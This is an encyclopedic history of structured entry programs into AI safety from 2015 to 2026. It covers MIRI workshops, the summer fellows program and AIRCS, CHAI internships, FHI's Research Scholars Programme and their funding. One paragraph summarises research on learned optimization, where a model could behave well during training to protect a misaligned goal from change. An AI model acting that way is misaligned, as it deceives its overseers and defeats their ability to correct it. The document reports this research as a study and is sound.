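# Structured entry programs into AI safety, 2015 to 2026

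## What an entry program is, and the field in 2015

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An entry program is a time-limited scheme, with admissions and a cohort or curriculum, designed to bring people into the field. Research grants, conferences and ordinary jobs have also brought people in, but they are not entry programs because they do not admit newcomers for a fixed period to prepare them for a next step.

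In this report, "entry program" means a program that leads to technical research. It excludes courses that prepare people only for AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that bear on AI). Some programs take both kinds of participant, and the totals include their governance places.

### Six forms of entry program

Entry programs between 2015 and 2026 took six recurring forms: retreats, internships, reading courses, bootcamps, mentored fellowships and company fellowships. They differ in what participants do each day and what organisers hope to gain. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was already running or supporting early versions of the retreat, the internship and the reading course.

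A retreat brings a group together for anything from a weekend to a few weeks. Participants take classes for part of the day, work on open problems in small groups, and spend the evenings talking with the researchers who teach them. They aren't expected to produce a finished result. The organiser wants to see how people think over many hours, which an application form cannot show, and to introduce people who might later work together. In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) reported that it had hosted six summer workshops and sponsored the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows program, and credited these events with job offers to two attendees. One of them, Scott Garrabrant, joined as a full-time researcher that December. MIRI ended the year with six researchers, so even one hire mattered a good deal.

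In an internship, one person or a few join an existing research group for a season and do part of its work. MIRI took on three interns in 2015. Two of them polished and consolidated older MIRI results, and the third worked on a project in type theory, the kind of formal logic behind many proof-checking programs. The group gets some labour, although supervising a beginner can take more time than the beginner saves, and it has a season to assess a possible colleague.

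In a reading course, participants read set articles at home and meet about once a week in a small group to discuss them, usually with a facilitator. They keep their job or degree during the course. Because each place costs the organiser little, a reading course can take far more people than a retreat, and the organiser hopes a minority will go on to something more demanding. The closest equivalents in 2015 were a ten-week seminar series on alignment at UC Berkeley, which MIRI helped organise, and a MIRI reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

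A bootcamp is full-time and technical. Participants write code for most of the day, often in pairs, working through exercises in which they build and train small neural networks or reproduce known results. The organiser aims to teach good programmers and mathematicians enough to do the engineering on a safety team, and does not expect them to produce new research.

In a mentored fellowship, participants spend most of their day on a research project. An established researcher sets or supervises the project and meets each participant perhaps once a week. The organiser usually recruits mentors from several institutions and places participants in streams, groups that work under one mentor or one team of mentors. Successful fellows leave with a first paper, or something close to it, and a reference from someone employers know. Two of the best-known examples are MATS, which began in 2021 as ML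 Alignment Theory Scholars, and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on problems in the field, includes both in its short list of places to start, as programs that pair newcomers with mentors.

Participants in company fellowships spend their days in much the same way, but an AI company runs the program and its own staff are the mentors. The company hopes to get publishable safety research and a trial period long enough to judge whom to hire. MIRI also wanted to find people to hire in 2015, but had far less money to spend on it.

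These categories overlap. A three-week retreat with a timetable is partly a course, and an internship at a large research center can closely resemble a fellowship.

### The field that newcomers could enter

In 2015 a graduate of any such program had few places to work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on the risks of superintelligent machines. It puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These totals are rough, because the industry share is based on a loose guess of $300,000 per researcher and the count leaves out academics who worked on related problems, such as software verification, for other reasons. Even so, the field was clearly much smaller than it is now. *AI safety field growth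 analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical research.

Paid research posts were scarce. MIRI hired four full-time research fellows in 2015 and its director moved out of research, so its research team grew from three people to six. It also had research associates at other institutions, most of whom were unpaid until MIRI began paying for the role after its summer fundraiser. A year later MIRI was still the largest technical safety group, with seven research fellows, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Google DeepMind was probably second, with three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had arrived at the end of 2016.

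Universities offered little more. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 survey of the field by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), lists five organisations. Three were at universities: FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The Cambridge and Stanford organisations were so new that Open Philanthropy had no budget figure for either. FHI did mostly broad strategic work and only a little technical research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, which later hosted interns regularly, did not open until August 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

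The main technical research agenda available was MIRI's own, agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making. MIRI divided it into three groups of problems: how to make an agent highly reliable, how to make it tolerate its designers' errors, and how to specify the values it should pursue. One problem in the reliability group was logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or computed. MIRI set two conditions. The probabilities should respect known logical relations, so if A is the claim that a computation outputs 3 and B the claim that it outputs 7, then P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1, even before anyone runs the computation. They should also follow observed patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, although nobody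 has proved that they do. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm for each condition, and the two seemed incompatible.

A newcomer to such problems needed logic and probability theory, while experience with neural networks was of little use. The agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. A machine-learning student who worried about AI risk in 2015 therefore had no obvious research program to join. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read alternative, appeared in June 2016.

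AI risk was getting more attention by 2015. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might pass very quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that the resulting system could pursue goals at odds with human interests. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. That month, leading researchers in universities and companies signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. MIRI credited the growing interest to the book and the conference, and raised $632,011 in its summer fundraiser, its largest up to then. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, later called the conference the turning point at which top academics began to take up AI risk.

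Coefficient Giving was unsure at the time whether the people who signed the letter thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. The letter covered many topics, and someone could have signed it out of concern for something else, such as the reliability of self-driving cars.

### The first large money

After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research, and FLI called for proposals, with about $6 million to award. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, concluded that good ones would be rejected for lack of money, and added $1,186,000. The addition also eased a limit on the round's spending because, by Open Philanthropy's account, Musk's gift had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, so a round with many one-year projects could not have spent it all.

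The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced on 1 July 2015 that 37 teams would share about $7 million, with up to three years of funding each. The $11 million in the title of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* covers the whole program, including about $4 million held back for later. FLI's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients without explaining the difference. Either figure for the round is about twice what the whole field spent in 2015, although very little of the money reached researchers before 2016.

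Almost none of the money paid for entry programs. The call for proposals had invited summer and winter schools for graduate students and postdocs, but most of the money went to established researchers. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research center. Two grants went to teaching, together about $200,000, or under 3 percent of the round. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops, received $111,757 to teach its skills to AI researchers, and SPARC, a CFAR summer program, received $88,050.

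The grants trained people indirectly, through the students and assistants the funded teams took on, and there were hopes in 2017 that these people would move to larger centers as the projects ended. Small budgets limited this training. Many of the three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, which Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) compares unfavourably with the cost of a single graduate student. The update also gives FLI's own count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's program officer, Daniel Dewey, thought, with low confidence, that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues also became more worried that some researchers might present work they would have done anyway as safety research, in which case a newcomer could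 finish such a project without having entered the field.

In its August 2015 survey, Open Philanthropy listed among its open questions whether a philanthropist could help by supporting PhD, postdoctoral or fellowship programs. Funders' attempts to do so make up much of the later history of entry programs.

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have jumpstarted the field from 2015 onward. This overstates its role in 2015, because MIRI had existed since 2000 and Musk supplied most of that year's new money. Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area in 2016 and has arguably been the field's main funder since. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017 as part of Effective Altruism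 Funds, has leaned toward grants to individuals. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), also from 2017, gave away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over that role in 2019. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, entered in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November, leaving the projects it had started in doubt. By 2026 the grantmakers also included the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which focuses on how AI systems and people can cooperate, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

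### An uneven record

Most figures about entry programs come from the people who ran them. Organisers write retrospectives when they have another round to fund or a success to report, and when a program fades out there may be nobody left with a reason to write one. MIRI's review of 2015 is typical. It names the two people who received job offers but doesn't say how many attended the events that led to those offers. It mentions the 36 local events that MIRI sponsored that year under the name MIRIx in only half a line. Some of those events may have changed someone's career, but it is now unlikely that anyone could find out which.

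Funders' evaluations are more candid but not independent either. FLI staff reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's accounts of the 2015 grants before publication, and Dewey had helped FLI run the competition he was assessing. The update also mostly leaves individual projects unnamed to avoid harming them. Volunteers have filled some of the gaps. Timelines aims to include the launch of each safety organisation and most Open Philanthropy grants, so it covers institutions but misses weekend workshops. Counts for the large recent programs are therefore much more reliable than counts for the small early ones, and an apparent jump in numbers can partly reflect better record-keeping.

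## The MIRI summer program and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

MIRI hired through workshops before it had a summer program. At these workshops, mathematicians and programmers spent a few days with MIRI's staff on open problems from its agenda. Nate Soares attended his first in December 2013, while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he wrote a dozen papers in the year before he became executive director in June 2015. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, attended the earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on cooperation between computer programs. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) listed him as a new recruit, but that December he postponed joining until 2016.

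In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's representative also described inviting some workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so that they would think about AI risk strategy as well as mathematics. MIRI had spent most of its history on strategic research, community-building and rationality training, but by 2013 it was leaving much of that work to other groups, including CFAR.

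Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work on this problem, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. She co-founded CFAR and later became its executive director. When MIRI wanted a longer program for newcomers, it turned to CFAR, and the resulting program combined a mathematics course with a reasoning workshop.

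### The summer fellows program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program first ran from 7 to 26 July 2015. MIRI created it with CFAR to help mathematicians and computer scientists contribute to alignment research. MIRI planned the program after the Puerto Rico conference, when it expected interest in alignment to grow, according to its *An Astounding Year* (2015).

The organisers put the MIRI summer program together in a hurry, announcing it in late April, about ten weeks before it began. They would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. Places were free, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites, and planned for participants with different backgrounds to teach one another. They thought the program could not have happened a year earlier, when fewer mathematicians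 took AI risk seriously.

*AI Summer Fellows Program*, the announcement of the 2018 run, lists four skills that the program was meant to build. The first was using CFAR's reasoning techniques, from its introductory and advanced workshops. The second was careful reasoning about philosophically confusing subjects, such as anthropics, which asks what observers can infer from the fact that they exist. The third was forecasting how AI might develop and what might make it safer. The fourth was technical research, which participants would try after crash courses in decision theory, logical uncertainty and reflection (how a system can reason about itself), paying attention to their own habits of thought as they worked.

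MIRI recruited one full-time and two part-time researchers from the first run, according to its *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The full-time recruit was Scott Garrabrant, then finishing a mathematics PhD at UCLA, whom MIRI described as one of the program's most impressive attendees. He was first author of three papers on logical uncertainty that came out of MIRI's research that year.

It is hard to know how much the program contributed to his hiring. Garrabrant had also attended the first of MIRI's 2015 workshops some weeks earlier, so MIRI already had some idea of his ability. The other three full-time researchers who joined that year arrived by other routes. Jessica Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, Andrew Critch had co-founded CFAR, and Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March, before the program existed. When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years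 in July 2016, it had doubts about CFAR's management and operations, with the possible exception of the summer program, which it understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

CFAR's grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) almost certainly did not pay for this first run. Rice and Naik raise the question because FLI recommended the $111,757 grant on 1 July 2015, six days before the program opened. But FLI paid out the money on 1 September, five weeks after the program had ended, and MIRI described itself as the program's sponsor. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) also gives CFAR's summary of the funded project, which was a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students, followed by efforts to keep in touch with them. This was probably "CFAR for ML", an experimental workshop that CFAR ran with an FLI grant in September 2016, although it seems to have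 had about 23 participants. It consisted of most of a standard CFAR workshop and an extra day on alignment.

The second run, in June 2016, lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat, and after a day of rest the participants took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda. They then spent three days working together on research topics, much as at an ordinary MIRI workshop, and took another day off. The last three days went to forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI researchers, discussions of how to think like someone attacking a system, and plans for future work. MIRI said the program's main purpose was to teach problem-solving skills and MIRI's own research program, and that finding people to hire was a useful by-product.

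In the same season, MIRI also ran a 22-day colloquium series with the Future of Humanity Institute for people already in research. It drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions for 17 talks and four weekend workshops, with about 15 present on any given day. Attendees thought the series needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

The summer program ran every year through 2019, and CFAR counted the 2019 run as the fifth. In 2018 it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program. The dates and numbers for four of the runs are below.

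| Year | Dates | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7–26 July | 20 days | at least 14 sought |
| 2016 | June | 16 days | 14 |
| 2018 | 27 June–14 July | 18 days | 20 to 24 planned |
| 2019 | August | 14 days | 31 |

By 2019 the program was larger and the organisers had more time to prepare. They took applications until the end of March, interviewed finalists in April and ran the program in August at CFAR's own venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Participants had to stay on site throughout and be free of large outside deadlines. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), the 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers did their own research and heard Critch and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, describe their research agendas. They also practised double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a smaller question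 whose answer would change both their minds.

The organisers had added material on where leading researchers disagreed about AI, and on why a problem might look urgent under one set of assumptions and irrelevant under another. They had also added practice in writing up unfinished ideas as blog posts, some of which participants published on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI risk.

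### An example of the mathematics

The prisoner's dilemma, a problem from decision theory, gives an idea of the research. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

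If the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing, the problem is to write a program that cooperates with others like itself but that a defector cannot exploit. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against one that behaved identically but differed by a single character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the paper that Bárász led, relied on proofs instead. A program can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate only if it finds one. If the opponent always defects, and the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), no such proof exists, so the program defects as well.

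It is less obvious what the program does against its own copy, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let C be the statement "the program cooperates with its copy", and let □C mean "there is a proof of C". The program's code makes it cooperate exactly when such a proof exists, so one can prove from the code that □C implies C. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "□C implies C" can also prove C. So a proof of C exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

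In this argument, the programs have unlimited time to look for proofs. In 2015 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, and used it to show that many realistic programs could cooperate in the same way. Other attempts failed, including a conjecture that Garrabrant proposed at the first 2015 workshop. It connected the length of proofs to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. MIRI reported that Sam Eisenstat had disproved both the original conjecture and a revised version.

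A strong mathematics student could start on problems like these within days, without equipment or data, which suited a program of two or three weeks. Skill at them became less useful when most of the field moved from agent foundations to experiments on trained models.

### The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

In February 2018 MIRI and CFAR held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop. Some CFAR staff had started the project more or less independently, and it grew into one of CFAR's main activities. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it. Rice and Naik count eight workshops in 2018 and many more in 2019. Salamon put the rate at about nine a year, with around 15 participants each. That is roughly 135 places a year, more than four times as many as the largest summer program.

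Each workshop lasted four days, or five including the evenings and travel at either end. Participants stayed in the Bodega Bay house, a former bed-and-breakfast, and paid nothing. MIRI promised in *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* to cover travel from anywhere in the world. During the day there were talks, classes, discussions and walks, and in the evening there were games, night hikes or more conversation.

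The summer program was for people who already had a serious interest in alignment and wanted to work on its mathematics. By 2019 the organisers were looking in particular for people drawn to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIRCS was for capable computer scientists who might know little about AI risk. MIRI recruited many of them from communities whose style of thinking it admired, such as functional programming, an approach that builds programs out of mathematical functions. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI, attended between eight and ten workshops to learn which arguments about AI risk persuaded people like him and which did not. Not everyone was a computer scientist, and one participant heard that someone with a PhD in economics had been invited.

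The summer fellows had several days for their own research, while AIRCS participants got a short overview of AI risk, with sessions on forecasting, different views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research paths. These alternated with sessions on CFAR's reasoning techniques. In one 70-minute talk, Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, compared the computing power of computers with that of all the neurons in living creatures. The comparison implied that existing supercomputers could simulate a human brain and that future ones could simulate the whole of evolution. Shlegeris then asked the audience what was wrong with the comparison.

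People who wanted to go further could return for an alumni workshop. Some attended several times over months or years before deciding whether to change careers.

In August 2019, after 18 months of workshops, CFAR counted eight alumni who had moved into new full-time jobs in AI safety. About half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part in the move. Several other alumni had gone into internships. MIRI and CFAR had probably filled about 200 workshop places by then, so around one place in 25 was followed by a new job. The rate per person was somewhat higher because some people attended more than once, and it could still rise because recent participants had had little time to change jobs. However, the eight include people who would have entered the field anyway. CFAR did not break them down by employer, so MIRI's own gain from AIRCS is unclear.

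### A rejected applicant's account

The most detailed description of AIRCS as a hiring process is *AIRCS Workshop* by Arthur, a candidate whom MIRI turned down. He writes that he was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory when he read a February 2019 post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers to apply to MIRI. He took an online quiz and had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher. MIRI then invited him to a workshop and gave him a paid two-day programming task. He attended the workshop as an internship candidate. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not take his application further for now.

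Arthur's main complaint was that the workshop asked him to be open in front of people who were judging him. Participants did several sessions of circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. They could also practise CFAR's techniques on a personal problem, and his biggest problem was that he needed a salary. The instructor who helped him with it might later have a say in whether he got one. The organisers also asked him to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result of his application. A MIRI staff member told him not to think of the event as a job interview. Arthur answered in his post that the organisers' view made no difference, since what happened there had decided his application.

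He also found the discussion of AI too general. After the talks he still did not know what a person could do about alignment, or what MIRI wanted developers for. He doubted that advanced AI was close, because he thought it would need fundamental discoveries that neither companies nor universities would fund. One staff member told him that his questions showed he did not understand the risks. He had already told MIRI about his doubts in the first interview, so he could not see why the workshop had been necessary.

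Shlegeris and Salamon both replied. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had made the difference. Before it, he had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, and the invitation was a gamble that had not worked out. He considered the gamble reasonable because Arthur was a good programmer and seemed worth involving. He admitted that the combination was awkward and that he did not know how to do it better, but he thought that he warned candidates about this and was unusually open with them. Arthur did not remember a warning, and said he would have wanted to know beforehand that Shlegeris rated his chances as low.

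Salamon, writing for CFAR, said that recruitment for MIRI was only part of the purpose. She was just as pleased when people went on to do research elsewhere or found that AI safety did not suit them. She thanked Arthur for describing what had distressed him and said that the organisers were slowly making small adjustments in response to feedback.

Arthur acknowledged that he was writing after a rejection. Several people corrected details, and he accepted that he had misremembered some things. He had also enjoyed much of the workshop, and one commenter suspected that the pressure affected him more than it affected most participants. But the recruiter agreed with his central point, that the same few days served as a course, a social gathering and an assessment. The objection applies less to most participants, who were not waiting for a decision on a job. For those who were, MIRI could easily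 have separated these functions, for example by deciding on the internship before the workshop or by letting other staff lead the personal exercises.

### Rationality training and recruitment

A wider argument about CFAR had begun before AIRCS existed. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, and answered objections in a second post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. Until then CFAR had presented its ordinary workshops as training in clear thinking for anyone. One reader was relieved that CFAR would now be open about its goals, but worried that it would attract fewer people, because many who had come to the San Francisco area for rationality and stayed to work on existential risk might not have come for existential risk alone. A donor stopped giving to CFAR and offered to support any new group that would teach rationality without favouring a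 cause.

Salamon defended the combination by arguing that intelligent people reason badly about alignment. In its grant proposal, which Kumar reproduces, CFAR argued that even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement about alignment, and that practice in overcoming them had been crucial to progress in the field. If this is true, a program that teaches only the mathematics leaves out something participants need. But the evidence was thin, because CFAR relied on the experience of leaders in a field that was then tiny. Its later count of AIRCS alumni in new jobs cannot show whether the training improved anyone's reasoning or the organisers had chosen capable people.

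The opposing worry is that a teacher who wants students to reach a certain conclusion is badly placed to teach them how to weigh the arguments for it. Salamon later acknowledged that CFAR had been more open about its mixed aims in some years than in others. Her concern about AI had influenced whom she admitted even while AI was absent from the official curriculum. Arthur raised a similar point from the participant's side, wondering why CFAR did not use its techniques for climate change or global poverty if they helped people face a frightening problem.

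AIRCS was less open to the charge of concealment than CFAR's ordinary workshops, since AI risk was in its name. Salamon also preferred not to discuss AI risk in detail with anyone who had not asked, because some people find the idea very distressing, and in one session she had participants list reasons why thinking about it might be a bad idea. But MIRI paid for the workshops largely because it needed to hire. The last ones took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic stopped them and MIRI gave up the research projects it had been hiring for.

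## Internships and scholar programs at university research centers

While MIRI and CFAR were running programs that lasted days or weeks, two university research centers began to take in newcomers for months or years. An apprentice in a research group usually has one supervisor and one project and hopes to end with a paper, whereas a newcomer at a retreat meets many researchers and tries several problems without having to finish anything. In the summer of 2018, an intern at Berkeley could spend twelve weeks on a single question. Participants in MIRI's program that summer spent 10 July writing blog posts, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 that resulted.

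The paper matters because people outside the host group can read it. MIRI learned a lot about its summer fellows by watching them work, but a PhD admissions committee or another employer could not use that knowledge. However, the host group has to supply a supervisor for every one or two newcomers, so it can take far fewer people.

### The CHAI internship

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, took its first interns in 2017, recruiting them jointly with MIRI. Applicants sent a CV, a piece of technical writing and a one- or two-page proposal for a problem they could make progress on over the summer. Most internships were planned to last about twelve weeks from early June, with basic living expenses paid. The organisers called the program somewhat experimental and warned that supervisors would guide the research but not teach the background. They expected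 to choose mainly PhD students, along with a few exceptional undergraduates and master's students who had already done research.

By 2023 the CHAI internship lasted 12 to 16 weeks and paid a fixed $5,000 a month at Berkeley or $3,500 a month remotely, according to *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* (2023). The selection process had also become longer. Staff first assessed applications on motivation, grades, experience and research potential. Applicants who passed took an online programming test. Mentors then interviewed the candidates who interested them, and a candidate with several offers could choose between mentors. Interns usually started in April or May, about half a year after the deadline. Candidates knew at each step that they were being assessed, which was not always clear to participants in the AIRCS workshops.

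CHAI had also begun accepting a cover letter in place of a research proposal, and most interns arrived without a project in mind. CHAI matched them with a mentor, usually a PhD student or postdoc, who already had an idea that suited their skills. This probably made the internship accessible to more people, because beginners can often work well on a good problem long before they can find one themselves.

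An intern at CHAI might work on problems like the one in "The Off-Switch Game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student, and his advisers published in 2017. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot does not know u, the action's value to the person. Acting at once is worth E[u], the expected value of u, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action only when u is positive, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

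Suppose that u is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does better by letting the person control the switch. If the robot were certain of u, it would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that the person judges the action correctly, and the advantage of waiting shrinks as the person makes more mistakes.

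Steven Wang, a Berkeley undergraduate, interned with Hadfield-Menell on extensions to inverse reward design, according to CHAI's *Our People*. In this method, an AI system treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted, and allows that they may have left something out.

Two other interns, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, co-wrote *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) with Rohin Shah, a CHAI PhD student, and two Berkeley professors. The paper is about preferences that designers forget to mention. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not think to add that it should not break the vase in its way. But if people have been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it. The paper's algorithm simulates how people with different preferences would have behaved before the robot arrived,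 and favours the preferences that make the room's present state most likely. The team tested it only in small simulated environments.

In *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019), CHAI named nine former interns from its first two years. Beth Barnes had taken a job at DeepMind and Chris Cundy had started a PhD at Stanford. Wang stayed at CHAI as a research engineer until 2021. CHAI claimed that its mentors saw projects through to publication, but named no papers and gave no count. It was more cautious in a later call for interns (CHAI, 2020), writing that a project "may culminate in a workshop or conference paper". The listing *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* claims that most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper, but an AI system wrote that summary, and it gives no figures either.

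Much of the money for interns has come from outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for their stipends, software and computing, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The grant went through BERI, a nonprofit. At Berkeley's 2023 rate of about $14,000 to $18,500 per intern, it could have paid for 27 to 36 interns if CHAI had spent all of it on stipends.

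The internship was still running in 2026. CHAI took applications for that year until 5 October 2025 and offered the same pay as in 2023, so inflation had reduced its value. In June 2026 CHAI listed ten possible mentors. Ben Plaut wanted to train models to notice unfamiliar inputs and then ask for help or do nothing. Jonathan Stray studied how search engines, chatbots and social media affect political conflict, and Sidhika Balachandar worked on fairness in healthcare, where data on patients' outcomes may be missing or biased. An intern could therefore spend the whole period on a project that counts as AI safety only under a broad definition. CHAI also offered a separate policy internship of the same length in 2024.

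### The interns' weekend of August 2018

In August 2018 the interns at CHAI and MIRI met for a weekend workshop on the foundations and open problems of AI safety. CHAI (2018) lists all 13 participants: five from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. They were probably a large share of that year's alignment interns worldwide. The same people also attended other events. Linda Linsefors, one of the MIRI interns, had written two posts at the summer program's writing day in July. Researchers from the two organisations had also met in April to work on shared problems.

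Several of the 13 are still well known in the field. Alex Turner, a CHAI intern, returned to the center as a research fellow in 2022 and then joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment. Lawrence Chan, who attended with the CHAI group, began a PhD at Berkeley under Anca Dragan and Russell. He worked on adversarial training and interpretability at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Since January 2023 he has worked at METR, which measures what AI models can do. Barnes, an intern in the earlier group, founded METR.

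Evan Hubinger, a MIRI intern, was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper considers what happens if training produces a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects models for their behaviour on the training data, where models with different goals may behave identically, so a model could pursue the wrong goal in new situations. It could even behave well during training to protect its goal from change. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect this but does not demonstrate it in a trained model. Researchers later studied the question in experiments.

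"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) had five authors, at least four of whom had been through an entry program. Scott Garrabrant attended the MIRI summer program in 2015, and Joar Skalse attended it in 2018. Evan Hubinger was an intern, and Chris van Merwijk joined the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford. The field was so small, however, that they might have met without the programs.

### The Research Scholars Programme

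In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced a two-year program with about six salaried posts for people early in their careers. FHI wanted them to work on "big-picture questions critical to humanity's wellbeing", such as whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world in the next two decades. It called this subject macrostrategy, the study of which present actions matter most for the long-term future. Some scholars worked on subjects other than AI, including pandemics, forecasting and moral philosophy.

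FHI wanted to create a more direct career path into its own kind of research. A doctoral student usually needs a supervisor who already works on the topic, and few university departments had anyone working on these questions. A two-year salary gave scholars time to learn a subject before committing to a PhD, a job or a new organisation.

FHI's program did not assign research questions, because it was meant to teach scholars how to choose them. A scholar who spent two years on someone else's question would get little practice in deciding whether a question was worth answering. *Research Scholars Programme* describes the ideal applicant as someone with many ideas who is unsure which to pursue. FHI advised people who had already settled on a topic to consider starting work on it at once with specialists, perhaps in a PhD. It also warned that the program might not suit anyone who wanted detailed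 supervision.

The application tested the same skill. Candidates listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then described two projects in more detail, including their biggest concerns about each. Those who won a place did not have to carry out either project. A trial task and an interview followed. Rose Hadshar, the program's manager, told one reader that applicants had failed by describing the value of their ideas too narrowly or by overlooking likely obstacles.

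Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Four times a year they could choose a six-week project under a supervisor, and in the second year they worked on a larger one for three to six months. Each scholar met a personal adviser every two weeks and reviewed progress every quarter with an advisory board the scholar had chosen. The program also provided weekly check-ins, seminars on unfinished work and money for research visits. FHI expected scholars to need less of this support as they gained experience.

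Places were hard to get. In *What percentage of people would you estimate were chosen from cold applications?*, Hadshar (2020) gave rough figures of 9 scholars from 150 applications for the first cohort, which started in October 2018, and 10 from 250 for the next. She planned to take eight in a third round. She recalled that just under half of those chosen had not known anyone on the selection committee before applying, a fairly high share for a field in which so many people knew one another.

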